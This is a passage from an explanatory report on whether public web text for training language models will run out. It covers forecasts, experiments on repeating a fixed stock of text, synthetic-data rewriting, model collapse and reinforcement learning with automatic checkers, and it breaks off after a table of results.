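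Transformer attributes the pause mainly to a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers and test new ideas. Developers had also found that they could improve a model more cheaply with reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI therefore used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

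This change reduced the demand for text, and effort has gone into later stages of training instead. After pretraining V4, for example, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, including mathematics and coding, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists, a form of distillation. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, describes in *Kimi K2* (2025) a large system that generates tasks for a model to practice using software tools. These methods depend much more on tasks and ways to check the answers than on additional web text.

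Demand for text could pick up again. According to Transformer, post-training has become expensive enough to rival pretraining, and Epoch AI's researchers doubted that it could keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year. You's forecast was that the first pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would come in 2027. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 58 trillion tokens, and if training compute then grew fivefold a year, the stock of public text would run out in 2029. But growth may well be slower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that rate too, the stock would last until about 2031.

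All these dates assume compute-optimal training, and *DeepSeek-V4* shows how far developers can depart from it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture of experts, with 1.6 trillion parameters of which only 49 billion are active for any one token, so pretraining it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 FLOP. The 20-to-1 rule calls for about 6 trillion tokens at that compute. If a developer kept DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to active parameters, it would use up 400 trillion tokens with a run of only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which could happen as early as 2027.

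The best ratio may be different for this kind of model, and a developer short of text can always build a bigger model. Still, developers' training choices could move the date when public text runs out by several years in either direction. The evidence to late 2026 is compatible with a shortage in 2027 or in the early 2030s.

### What continued progress can tell us

AI models have kept improving at about the same rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one scale. In late 2025 the index was rising by 13 to 18 points a year, according to a copy of Epoch AI's dashboard on Longterm Wiki. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year.

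The index is weak evidence that worries about data were overblown. The largest disclosed training sets are only about a tenth of the effective stock, so developers should have been able to keep going whether or not the limit will eventually slow them down. Even a developer that had just run out would be hard to spot, because by the scaling-law calculation, a larger model makes up for most of the missing text in the first year.

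Continued progress does weaken the stronger claim that models can improve only if their training sets keep growing. Disclosed sets have hardly grown since April 2025, while the index has risen by about as much as before. This evidence is limited because the companies with the highest scores don't disclose their data, but OpenAI's decision to spend less on pretraining GPT-5 also weakens the claim.

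The index may also be rising fastest in the subjects that depend least on text. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead. Models can easily practise mathematics by reinforcement learning, because a program can often check the answer, but they can't work out obscure facts that way. DeepSeek reports that its smaller V4 model, Flash, roughly matches Pro on reasoning tasks when given longer to think but still trails it on tests of knowledge. DeepSeek attributes this gap to Flash's size, since the two models trained on almost the same amount of text. But if extra thinking can't make up for a smaller model's lack of knowledge, it probably can't make up for missing text either. A data shortage could therefore hold back knowledge of specialised subjects while the average score continued to rise.

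We can infer little from this about the effects of a law that closed off text. The limit hasn't mattered so far because the web has had text to spare, but a strict enough law could remove all of that surplus at once. If a law put nine-tenths of the effective stock out of reach, about 30 trillion tokens would remain, slightly less than DeepSeek and Alibaba have already used.

### Languages with less text

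Text is already scarce in many languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), an article in The Next Web, cites figures from the internet tracker W3Techs that put Chinese at only 1.3% of web content and English at nearly half. Much Chinese writing sits on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share it with outside developers. Stan also reports that Chinese publishers have begun to prohibit AI training on their work.

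If 1.3% of the effective stock were Chinese, that would be about 4 trillion tokens. This figure is very rough because estimates of how the web divides between languages vary widely. Those that Villalobos and colleagues found for the English share ranged from 20% to 59%. But even if the true figure for Chinese were several times higher, DeepSeek couldn't have filled a training set of 33 trillion tokens with Chinese web pages.

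Yet Chinese developers have published some of the largest training sets in the world, and DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model is only about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. These developers must be relying heavily on other languages or on synthetic text. A shortage in one language evidently doesn't prevent a developer from building a strong model. It's more likely to affect how well the model writes that language and how much it knows about topics people discuss mainly in that language.

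Stan writes that, unlike with chips, "there is no hardware workaround" for the shortage. Translation is a partial software workaround. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia had a model translate selected English documents into twelve priority languages, most of them Indian, and check the results. Indian-language text, both synthetic and natural, then made up 10% of a further training run of 100 billion tokens. In earlier tests, a 10% share had brought substantial gains, and larger shares added progressively less. Translation can teach a model to use a language, but it can't supply local knowledge missing from the English documents.

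In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. The plan will do little to increase the supply of ordinary Chinese prose. But developers in any country would struggle to find most of this kind of data on the public web, so the plan could give Chinese companies an advantage in those industries if it works.

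### Pages written by machines

The forecast covers human writing, but more and more new text comes from models. Villalobos and colleagues note that OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. Over a year this comes to about 46 trillion tokens, nearly half their estimate of the distinct web text worth keeping. Only some of this output ends up on public pages, but that portion makes the number of pages a worse measure of how much people have written.

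The stock of human-written text could also stop growing. Villalobos and colleagues found no upward trend in the size of Google's index over the past decade, perhaps because old pages disappear or Google drops the less useful ones. If the index stays the same size and machine-written pages take up more of it, it will hold fewer human-written pages.

This would hardly change the date of a shortage. If the effective stock stayed at 300 trillion tokens instead of growing to 400 trillion, developers would run out about four months sooner. Older crawls remain available, so the human writing in them isn't lost. Finding new human text about recent events and new tools is harder, and there may not be much of it. The data that Nvidia released with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes 173 billion tokens of new code, collected up to September 2025 from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. This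 is less than 1% of the size of the corpus Nvidia used for the smaller Super model.

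## Experiments that reuse a fixed stock of text

The forecast that public text will last until about 2028 assumes that training on the same text repeatedly is equivalent to having two to five times as much of it. Recent experiments have tested this assumption by repeating the same text many times. They suggest that a developer with plenty of compute can get a good deal more out of a fixed stock of text, but only by changing how it trains its models.

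### The falling value of repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained models on web text from C4, some for as many as 64 epochs, and fitted a formula for how much the repeated text was worth. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the effective amount of data is

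D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

D′ then replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. After R repeats, one more repeated token is worth e^(−R/R*) times as much as a fresh one, and repetition cannot raise D′ above U × (1 + R*).

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) later estimated R* at about 24 on the 2023 runs and about 8 on its own runs. If R* is 15, between these two estimates, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text. Another repeated token is worth 37% of a fresh one after 16 epochs, and only 7% after 40. This roughly matches the finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that the first four epochs were almost as good as fresh text, and that more repetition brought useful gains until about 16 epochs and no gains after about 40.

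In this formula, another pass can be useless but never harmful, partly because Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it without most of the runs in which too much repetition had made the model worse.

### What unlimited compute could add

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with limited text and unlimited compute. They trained models of between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, for which the 20-to-1 rule recommends 10 million parameters.

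Kim and colleagues first tried the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both eventually made the results worse because the models overfit. With too many epochs, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model started to rise, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they could get this way was 3.75.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard form of regularisation (any method that discourages overfitting). Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. Kim and colleagues tuned it separately for each model, along with the number of epochs and the size of the training steps, and found that the best strength rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest.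 Larger models then always did better, and their losses followed a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving 3.43 as the estimated loss of an infinitely large model. On the curve, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is within 0.04 of this limit, so the extrapolation is short. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds changed the estimate by at most 0.02.

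Several small models did better than one big one when combined in an ensemble, which averages its members' predictions. Kim and colleagues trained the members separately, with different random starting points and the text in a different order, so each learned somewhat different patterns. Three 300-million-parameter models together achieved a loss below the 3.43 limit. With infinitely many members, the estimated loss would be 3.34, or 3.27 if each trained for more epochs with less weight decay. Members seem able to overfit a little more when the others balance them. If both the number of members and their size could grow without limit, the estimated loss would be 3.17, though this figure is extrapolated from other extrapolations.

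To express these gains as data, Kim and colleagues ran the usual recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, then fitted a curve to the results to estimate how much text it would need to match each new recipe. It would need 2.29 times as much to match strong weight decay at its limit and 5.17 times as much to match ensembles at theirs. The factors were lower for the models they actually trained, at 2.09 for the best single model and 3.75 for five models of 1.4 billion parameters. These factors are large because loss falls slowly as text is added. Cutting the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 removes only about a third of the reducible loss, but doing so with more text alone would take about five times as much.

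Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of them. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation. They had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Distilling a single model into a new one of the same size could also improve on the original model.

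The best ensemble also beat the best model without strong regularisation on three tests of basic science and everyday physical reasoning, by about 9% on average. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, extra training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the 73-billion-token run used default settings. Changing one of those settings, the batch size, had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

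### When another pass does harm

Lovelace and colleagues measured the damage from repetition directly. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. After fitting the Chinchilla formula to the single-epoch runs, they used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were fresh. The actual losses were higher than predicted, and the gap was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty for this:

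L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

In this law, repeated tokens count in full towards the data penalty, but each repeat also adds to a penalty for overfitting. Doubling the model's size or halving the amount of unique text doubles the overfitting penalty. The law explained 95% of the variation among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. A version with four fitted constants in the overfitting penalty, which allows each repeat to do more damage than the last, explained 99%.

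Muennighoff and colleagues used their law to recommend spending extra compute on more epochs with a smaller model, while Lovelace and colleagues used theirs to recommend a larger model and fewer epochs. The disagreement comes from the basic Chinchilla constants in the 2023 analysis, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from another group's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among their own single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those single-epoch runs, the figure rose to 99%, and the 2023 formula also implied that larger models and fewer epochs were better.

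They then trained the models that each law predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula, applied as if repeated text were fresh, gave 390 million parameters and 8 epochs. That model reached a perplexity of 18.95. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) With twice the compute, the formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and perplexity worsened to 20.44. For the same larger budget, the overfitting law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and perplexity was 17.73.

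Strong weight decay helped here too. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P from 0.023 to 0.007, about 70%. But it made single-epoch training slightly worse, so it is worth using only when a developer has a lot of compute relative to its text.

### Ten times the compute on the same text

Suppose a developer has 500 million unique tokens and its compute rises from 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Lovelace and colleagues fitted both the 2023 formula and their own four-constant law to the same runs, so we can use their constants to find the best model under each. Compute is 6 × N × U × (1 + R), so with U fixed, a tenfold increase in compute lets the developer raise the product of model size (N) and number of epochs (1 + R) tenfold.

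| Law | Best run before | Best run after |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text loses value (2023) | 200 million parameters, 3.3 epochs, loss 3.13 | 1.0 billion parameters, 6.6 epochs, loss 2.75 |
| Repeated text adds overfitting (2026) | 170 million parameters, 3.9 epochs, loss 3.11 | 2.4 billion parameters, 2.7 epochs, loss 2.92 |
| The 2026 law with strong weight decay | 260 million parameters, 2.6 epochs, loss 3.20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 4.7 epochs, loss 2.83 |

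The laws nearly agree at the smaller budget. At the larger one, the 2023 formula predicts a drop in loss of 0.38, about twice what the overfitting law predicts with ordinary weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues trained a model very close to each recommendation. The model with about a billion parameters, trained for seven epochs, reached a loss of 2.96, much worse than the 2.75 in the table. The larger model, trained for three epochs, reached 2.88, slightly better than the overfitting law predicted.

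A sensible developer would use ordinary weight decay at the smaller budget and strong weight decay at the larger one, which gives a predicted fall of 0.28. With unlimited fresh text, the predicted fall with the same constants is 0.42. In this example, the fixed stock of text removes about a third of the benefit of ten times the compute, and it would remove more than half without the stronger weight decay.

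### Diffusion models and hidden words

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in a random share of a passage's tokens that have been hidden, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the same passage keeps giving the model new exercises. Ni et al. and Prabhudesai et al. reported in 2025 that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when developers have little text and repeat it many times.

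Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this result but found that most of diffusion's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a poorly regularised ordinary model. They trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens. At 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered these losses to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. Gao and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a model of 0.6 billion parameters.

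Diffusion could still prove better for larger models. Its reported loss is an upper bound, so the true loss may be lower, and Xu and colleagues trained the diffusion models with a weight decay they had tuned for ordinary ones. The gap in loss between the two types also shrank from 0.11 at 140 million parameters to 0.02 at 664 million. But diffusion takes a lot of compute. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion models did best after 141 to 789 epochs, while the strongly regularised ordinary models of the same sizes needed 16 or 32.

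Hiding tokens also helps an ordinary model. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both in the original passage and in a copy with up to half the tokens hidden. This requires extra compute during training but none when people use the model. When added to strong weight decay, the method reduced the loss at every size they tested, by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that the improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The method also reduced the loss on computer code. The most striking test result, a rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it looks because guessing would get 50%.

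### When only one kind of text is scarce

A developer is more likely to have plenty of general web text but too little of a particular kind, such as German or mathematics, than to run short of everything at once. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this situation in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, using models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In their main experiments, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with as much English as the model needed, repeating only the German.

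The best number of repetitions rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. For example, a model with 539 million parameters did best on German when German made up 1.9% of its training text. The model trained on about 54 billion tokens in total, and the German text contained only 50 million unique tokens, so it saw each of them about 20 times. Sedova and colleagues argue that the constant supply of fresh English text prevents the model from overfitting to the German. They found similar patterns with French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

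These results concern loss on the scarce kind of text, and the best mixture for German may not be best for everything else. The recommended mixtures are also approximate. When Sedova and colleagues used their own scaling law to choose the share of scarce text, the typical run needed about a third more training tokens than the best mixture to reach the same loss.

Repeating a small set of the best text sometimes works less well than adding text of lower quality. Sedova and colleagues compared a dataset of the top 1% of web pages by quality, about 26 million tokens, with a larger one drawn from the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss was 2.80 with the smaller dataset and 2.33 with the larger one. A developer that lost access to much of the best text would therefore do better to add slightly worse text than to keep repeating what remained.

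### Why the recommended number of epochs varies so much

The best number of epochs ranges from two to several hundred, depending on the study. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the figures measure different things. Muennighoff and colleagues' figure of four epochs is roughly how long repeated text stays almost as good as fresh text. In the same experiments, a developer with no fresh text would have done best to stop much later.

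Regularisation explains a good part of the remaining disagreement. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the optimal number of epochs under Lovelace and colleagues' law is 2 with ordinary weight decay but 6 with strong weight decay. When they trained both configurations, the model with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 for the other.

The best number of epochs also depends on model size, because larger models memorise text faster. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it fell from 16 for the two smaller models to 8 for the two larger ones. Xu and colleagues found that with 400 million unique tokens, a 72-million-parameter model did best with 64 epochs and a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 32. Both groups ignored how much compute training used. Lovelace and colleagues fixed the total compute, so every extra epoch left less for a larger model.

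The studies also measure loss at different times. Lovelace and colleagues record it at the end of training, when an overfitted model may already have become worse. Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss at any point in the run, since a developer could stop there and keep that version. The overfitting penalty in their law doesn't depend on the number of epochs, so more training never raises the predicted loss.

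The best number of epochs can therefore get very high. In an example with a fixed budget, Bryant and Liu raise the price of a unique token from the cost of 10^10 FLOP to that of 10^12, which would be about $1 per million tokens if a dollar bought 10^18 FLOP. The best number of epochs rises from 2.7 to 80, and the lowest achievable loss rises from 2.14 to 2.30. At ten times that price, they reach 1,250 epochs and 2.66. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the example shows the direction in which a higher price would push a developer, but not how far. It also shows that repetition doesn't fully make up for expensive text, even under a law this favourable to repetition.

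### How far the results reach

The 2025 and 2026 experiments are tiny compared with frontier training runs. Kim and colleagues compared their recipes on datasets of at most 1.6 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 20,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues argue that the gain in data efficiency should persist, because loss falls at a similar rate with more text under all their recipes. But they fitted each recipe's loss curve to only four points.

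Long extrapolations of this kind can go badly wrong. Kim and colleagues' curves predict a loss of about 1.9 even with unlimited text. Xu and colleagues' best-fitting law predicts a loss of about 0.84 for an infinitely large model trained on 100 trillion unique tokens. Both groups used text from the same web collection, so at least one of these predictions must be far off. Both fits work well on the runs they were meant to describe.

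Compute is a more immediate obstacle. Kim and colleagues' ensemble had five 1.4-billion-parameter models. If each trained for 16 epochs, as their tuning rule recommends, the ensemble used about 11,000 times as much compute as a 10-million-parameter model would use for one pass over the same text. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer whose text had just run out would wait almost six years for an increase that large. The wait for strong weight decay would be about three years, since in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments it became worthwhile at between 130 and 170 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass. Nobody knows whether these ratios are the same for frontier models.

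If the gains did carry over in full, they would delay a shortage but not prevent one. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, the 2.29-fold gain from strong weight decay would postpone the date when text runs out by about a year, and the 5.17-fold gain from ensembles would postpone it by just under two. These delays would come on top of the benefit of ordinary repetition, which the forecast already includes. Training sets disclosed since 2024 suggest that developers' demand for text may be growing more slowly, which would make the delays longer. At 1.5-fold growth a year, the gain from ensembles would delay the shortage by about four years.

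## Experiments with data made by models

A developer that is short of text but has compute to spare can also have a model write new training data. Developers already do this on a large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* lists about 800 billion tokens of generated computer code in the training mix for Arcee's largest model, in addition to the reworded web pages. Generated data can replace human writing only if it contains something that the model being trained still needs to learn, so the source of its information matters.

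### Four ways to turn compute into data

The simplest method is rephrasing. A developer has a model, called the generator, rewrite a web page in another form, such as a tutorial or a table. The model being trained then sees the page's facts in several wordings, so it gains less from memorising any one wording. But the generator may add mistakes or facts from its own training. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a model with about 1 billion parameters turn web pages into questions and answers, and only 35% of the results were faithful to the page. The share rose to 96% after they trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with faithfulness as part of the reward.

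A generator can also write from a short prompt, without a source page. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) picked keywords from web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters about them. The keywords contribute almost no information, so the content of the chapters comes from the generator's parameters, and ultimately from its training text, including any errors and gaps in that text.

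Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the developer can run the teacher itself, the student can learn from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. After "she sat down by the", a web page might provide only the next word, "river", while a teacher might give 40% to "river", 25% to "fire" and 20% to "window", which is much more informative. Outsiders usually get only the teacher's text, but a student can learn from that too. Because the teacher's training may include data that the student's developer never had, this may offer a way round a data levy. Rephrasing with a stronger generator is also partly distillation, which makes many experiments hard to interpret.

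In reinforcement learning, the training data are the model's own attempts at a task, and training makes those that pass a check more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in words is to maximise

average score − β × (drift from the starting model)

where β sets how strongly to discourage drift. The new information comes from the checker and from whoever wrote the tasks. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit per attempt, when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits, and if it never succeeds, the checks teach it nothing. So the method needs a lot of compute and a model that can already solve some of the tasks. But a correct proof found this way may be one that nobody has ever written down.

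### Mixing synthetic text into pretraining

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Both groups had plenty of human text. Yu and Xiong instead simulated a shortage, as did Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*.

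| Comparison | Parameters of the trained models | Synthetic text | Gain | Where more stopped helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 3 billion | Rephrased web pages | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training | About 30% of the mix |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Pages rewritten in teaching formats | Average test score of 16.8 instead of 13.8 | 60% to 80% of the mix |
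| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | Up to 32 rewrites of each page | Worth 1.48 times as much real text | About 32 rewrites |
| Yu and Xiong | 400 million to 2 billion | Faithful rewrites, updated during training | Worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition | Three rounds of rewriting |

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, synthetic text worked best when mixed with human text. Models trained only on rephrased web pages did no better than models trained on ordinary web pages, and models trained only on synthetic textbook chapters did clearly worse. A mix of one third synthetic textbooks and two thirds web text overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds textbooks never did. The web text was unfiltered Common Crawl, so part of the large gain from rephrasing probably came from cleaning up bad pages.

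Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a carefully filtered web collection. Training on it gave an average score of 13.8. An even mix of web text and pages rewritten as mathematical problems scored 15.3, and the rewritten pages alone scored 15.2. When the pages were rewritten as tutorials instead, the mix scored 14.3 and the tutorials alone scored 12.3. Rewriting also lowered scores on some tests. Rewriting pages as tables added almost 19 points on a test of reading comprehension but cut the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday descriptions, from 9.3 to 7.7. Some of the gain may come from making the training text look like the tests.

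Rewriting can also make use of text that developers would otherwise throw away. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewrites of low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. If rewriting made the whole web usable instead of about a fifth of it, the shortage that Villalobos and colleagues forecast would come about 1.8 years later.

The best share of synthetic text is still unclear. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary human writing, a measure that favours human text, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests, many of them with questions about facts or passages. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports lower best shares in training runs of about a trillion tokens, roughly 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. The best share rose with model size in those runs, whereas Kang and colleagues found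 that larger models tolerated less synthetic text. Neither trend can be safely extended to a frontier model hundreds of times larger.

### Rewriting when human text is scarce

Kim and colleagues started with 200 million tokens of web text and the strong weight decay that had worked best in the group's earlier experiments on repetition. Adding 32 rewrites of each page lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41. They did better by treating everything made from one page as a single long document. Joining the rewrites together and putting the original page last worked as well as having 1.64 times as much real text. Splitting the page into pieces and inserting a generated explanation before each new piece raised that figure to 1.80. The model could train on these long documents for about five times as many steps before it overfitted.

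If the 1.80-fold gain held for frontier models, it would delay a shortage by about eight months if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, or a year and a half if they grow 1.5-fold. It could also add to other gains. Rewriting lowered the estimated limit for ensembles by at least 0.12. Self-distillation, which trains a model on text from an earlier model of the same size trained on the same data, left that limit almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the theory that self-distillation only gives one model the benefit of a two-model ensemble.

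Yu and Xiong kept changing the rewrites as training went on. They gave each model a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends and trained it until it stopped improving. Then they retrained the generator to produce text that was well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model at that point. They added the new text to the training set and started again. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6% on nine tests, compared with 54.5% when trained on repeated text and 57.8% when trained for the same amount on fresh text.

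The apparent advantage over fresh text calls for some caution. The model did better on a test of commonsense questions (47% against 42%) but worse on HellaSwag (54% against 56%). Yu and Xiong also used FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, to judge how useful each rewrite was, which may have steered the generator towards text that resembles a test. Kim and colleagues found smaller gains, but their results are probably a better guide to how far rewriting can replace ordinary prose, because they measured loss on web pages and compared against a well-regularised baseline.

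Both pairs of experiments used a generator already trained on other text. Kim and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on vastly more than 200 million tokens. A frontier developer that had used up the web would have no generator trained on more text than its new model. A theorem called the data processing inequality also implies that rewriting a text can't add information about the world that was in neither the text nor the generator. On this view, the gains could simply be distillation, the transfer of what the generator had already learned.

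The evidence suggests that the gains from rewriting are not only distillation. If they came mostly from the generator's own knowledge, larger generators should help more. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from generators above 1 billion parameters, even for a student with 6.2 billion, and Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than one with 8 billion. Kim and colleagues report that rewriting helped even more when the student was five times larger. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at a factual task by training on its own rewrites. The theorem limits how much information a page contains, but a model that has read a page once or twice has usually learned only part of it.

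Stanford University's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, finds "no definitive evidence" that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. It says that mixing synthetic and real data can speed up training five- to tenfold but doesn't surpass real data in the end. This judgement relies on papers from 2025, and the newer experiments make it look slightly too pessimistic about how far a limited stock of real data can stretch. However, those experiments still start from human text, and their gains level off. The survey is much more positive about synthetic data for post-training.

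### Model collapse

A different problem arises when each model trains on the output of the one before. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance as successive generations of models use more and more generated data. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024. In their basic design, a model trained on real data generates a new training set, the next model trains on that, and so on. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase turns up once in a million sentences and a model generates a million sentences, the phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing, in which case the next model can't learn it.

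Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers don't have to throw the old data away. If they keep the real data and add each generation's output to it, they can avoid collapse. A simple example shows why. Suppose each generation fits a line to data from the previous line, and the random noise in one batch adds one unit of squared error. If each batch replaces the last, the error after ten generations is ten units, and it keeps growing. If the batches accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data in generation t. Its noise moves the line 1/t as far and adds only 1/t² units of squared error, so the total is

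1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. The generated data does some damage, but the damage has a limit.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for data that follow a normal distribution. Collapse is unavoidable when model-made data fully replace real data, even with larger samples, but keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

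More worryingly, Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even a tiny fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, an effect they called strong model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts that share at 0.1%, while Kang and colleagues describe the same work as showing the effect at 1%, in a small model trained on children's stories. Generated text may be wrong in a consistent way, so collecting more of the same mixture wouldn't average out the error. This could matter a great deal for text collected from the web. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI has written more than half of newly published online articles since January 2025.

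Kang and colleagues found no such effect from rephrased text in training runs of up to 100 billion tokens, even when it made up a third or two thirds of the mix. Training on generated textbook chapters did raise the loss in many subjects, much as the theory predicts, probably because the rephrased text is based on varied human pages, while the textbooks contain only what the generator tends to write. But Kang and colleagues tested only a single generation. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more realistic six-stage design, in which new real data keeps arriving but its share of the total falls from 100% to 15%. It still treats collapse as a danger, and measures how many rounds pass before performance falls below a set level.

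Text can also become too uniform within a single generation. Niklaus and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen 3 began 7,619 of 10,000 mathematical problems with the same label. Another generator, SmolLM2, was messier and included a complete solution only 68% of the time in a smaller sample, yet models trained on its text performed better. Training the generator carefully also helps. In a sample of 500 texts, 99% of Yu and Xiong's rewrites stayed in the same topic group as the original after this training, compared with 42% before.

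### Subjects with a reliable checker

A shortage of text is less of a problem for mathematics and computer code than for most subjects because a program can check the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists several ways to check them, including algebra software and proof checkers for mathematics, test programs for code, and the final result for games. A model can produce many different correct solutions to one problem without anyone writing them, and some may be better than anything in the pretraining text. The checker has to be good, though. If the tests cover only three inputs, the model can learn to give the right output for only those three.

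No program can reliably tell a good history essay or piece of advice from a fluent bad one. Software can check a simple fact against a database, but only if someone has already put the fact there. *RLPR* (2025) does without a separate checker by rewarding reasoning that makes a known reference answer more probable. Another option is to train a reward model on people's preferences and use it to score new answers. Both methods reduce the need for human writing but still depend on human answers or judgements.

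Practice in a checkable subject could reduce this problem if the skills carried over to other subjects. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 math problems with a rule-based checker, and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests with a reward model.

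| Test | Before | After mathematics with a checker | After chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

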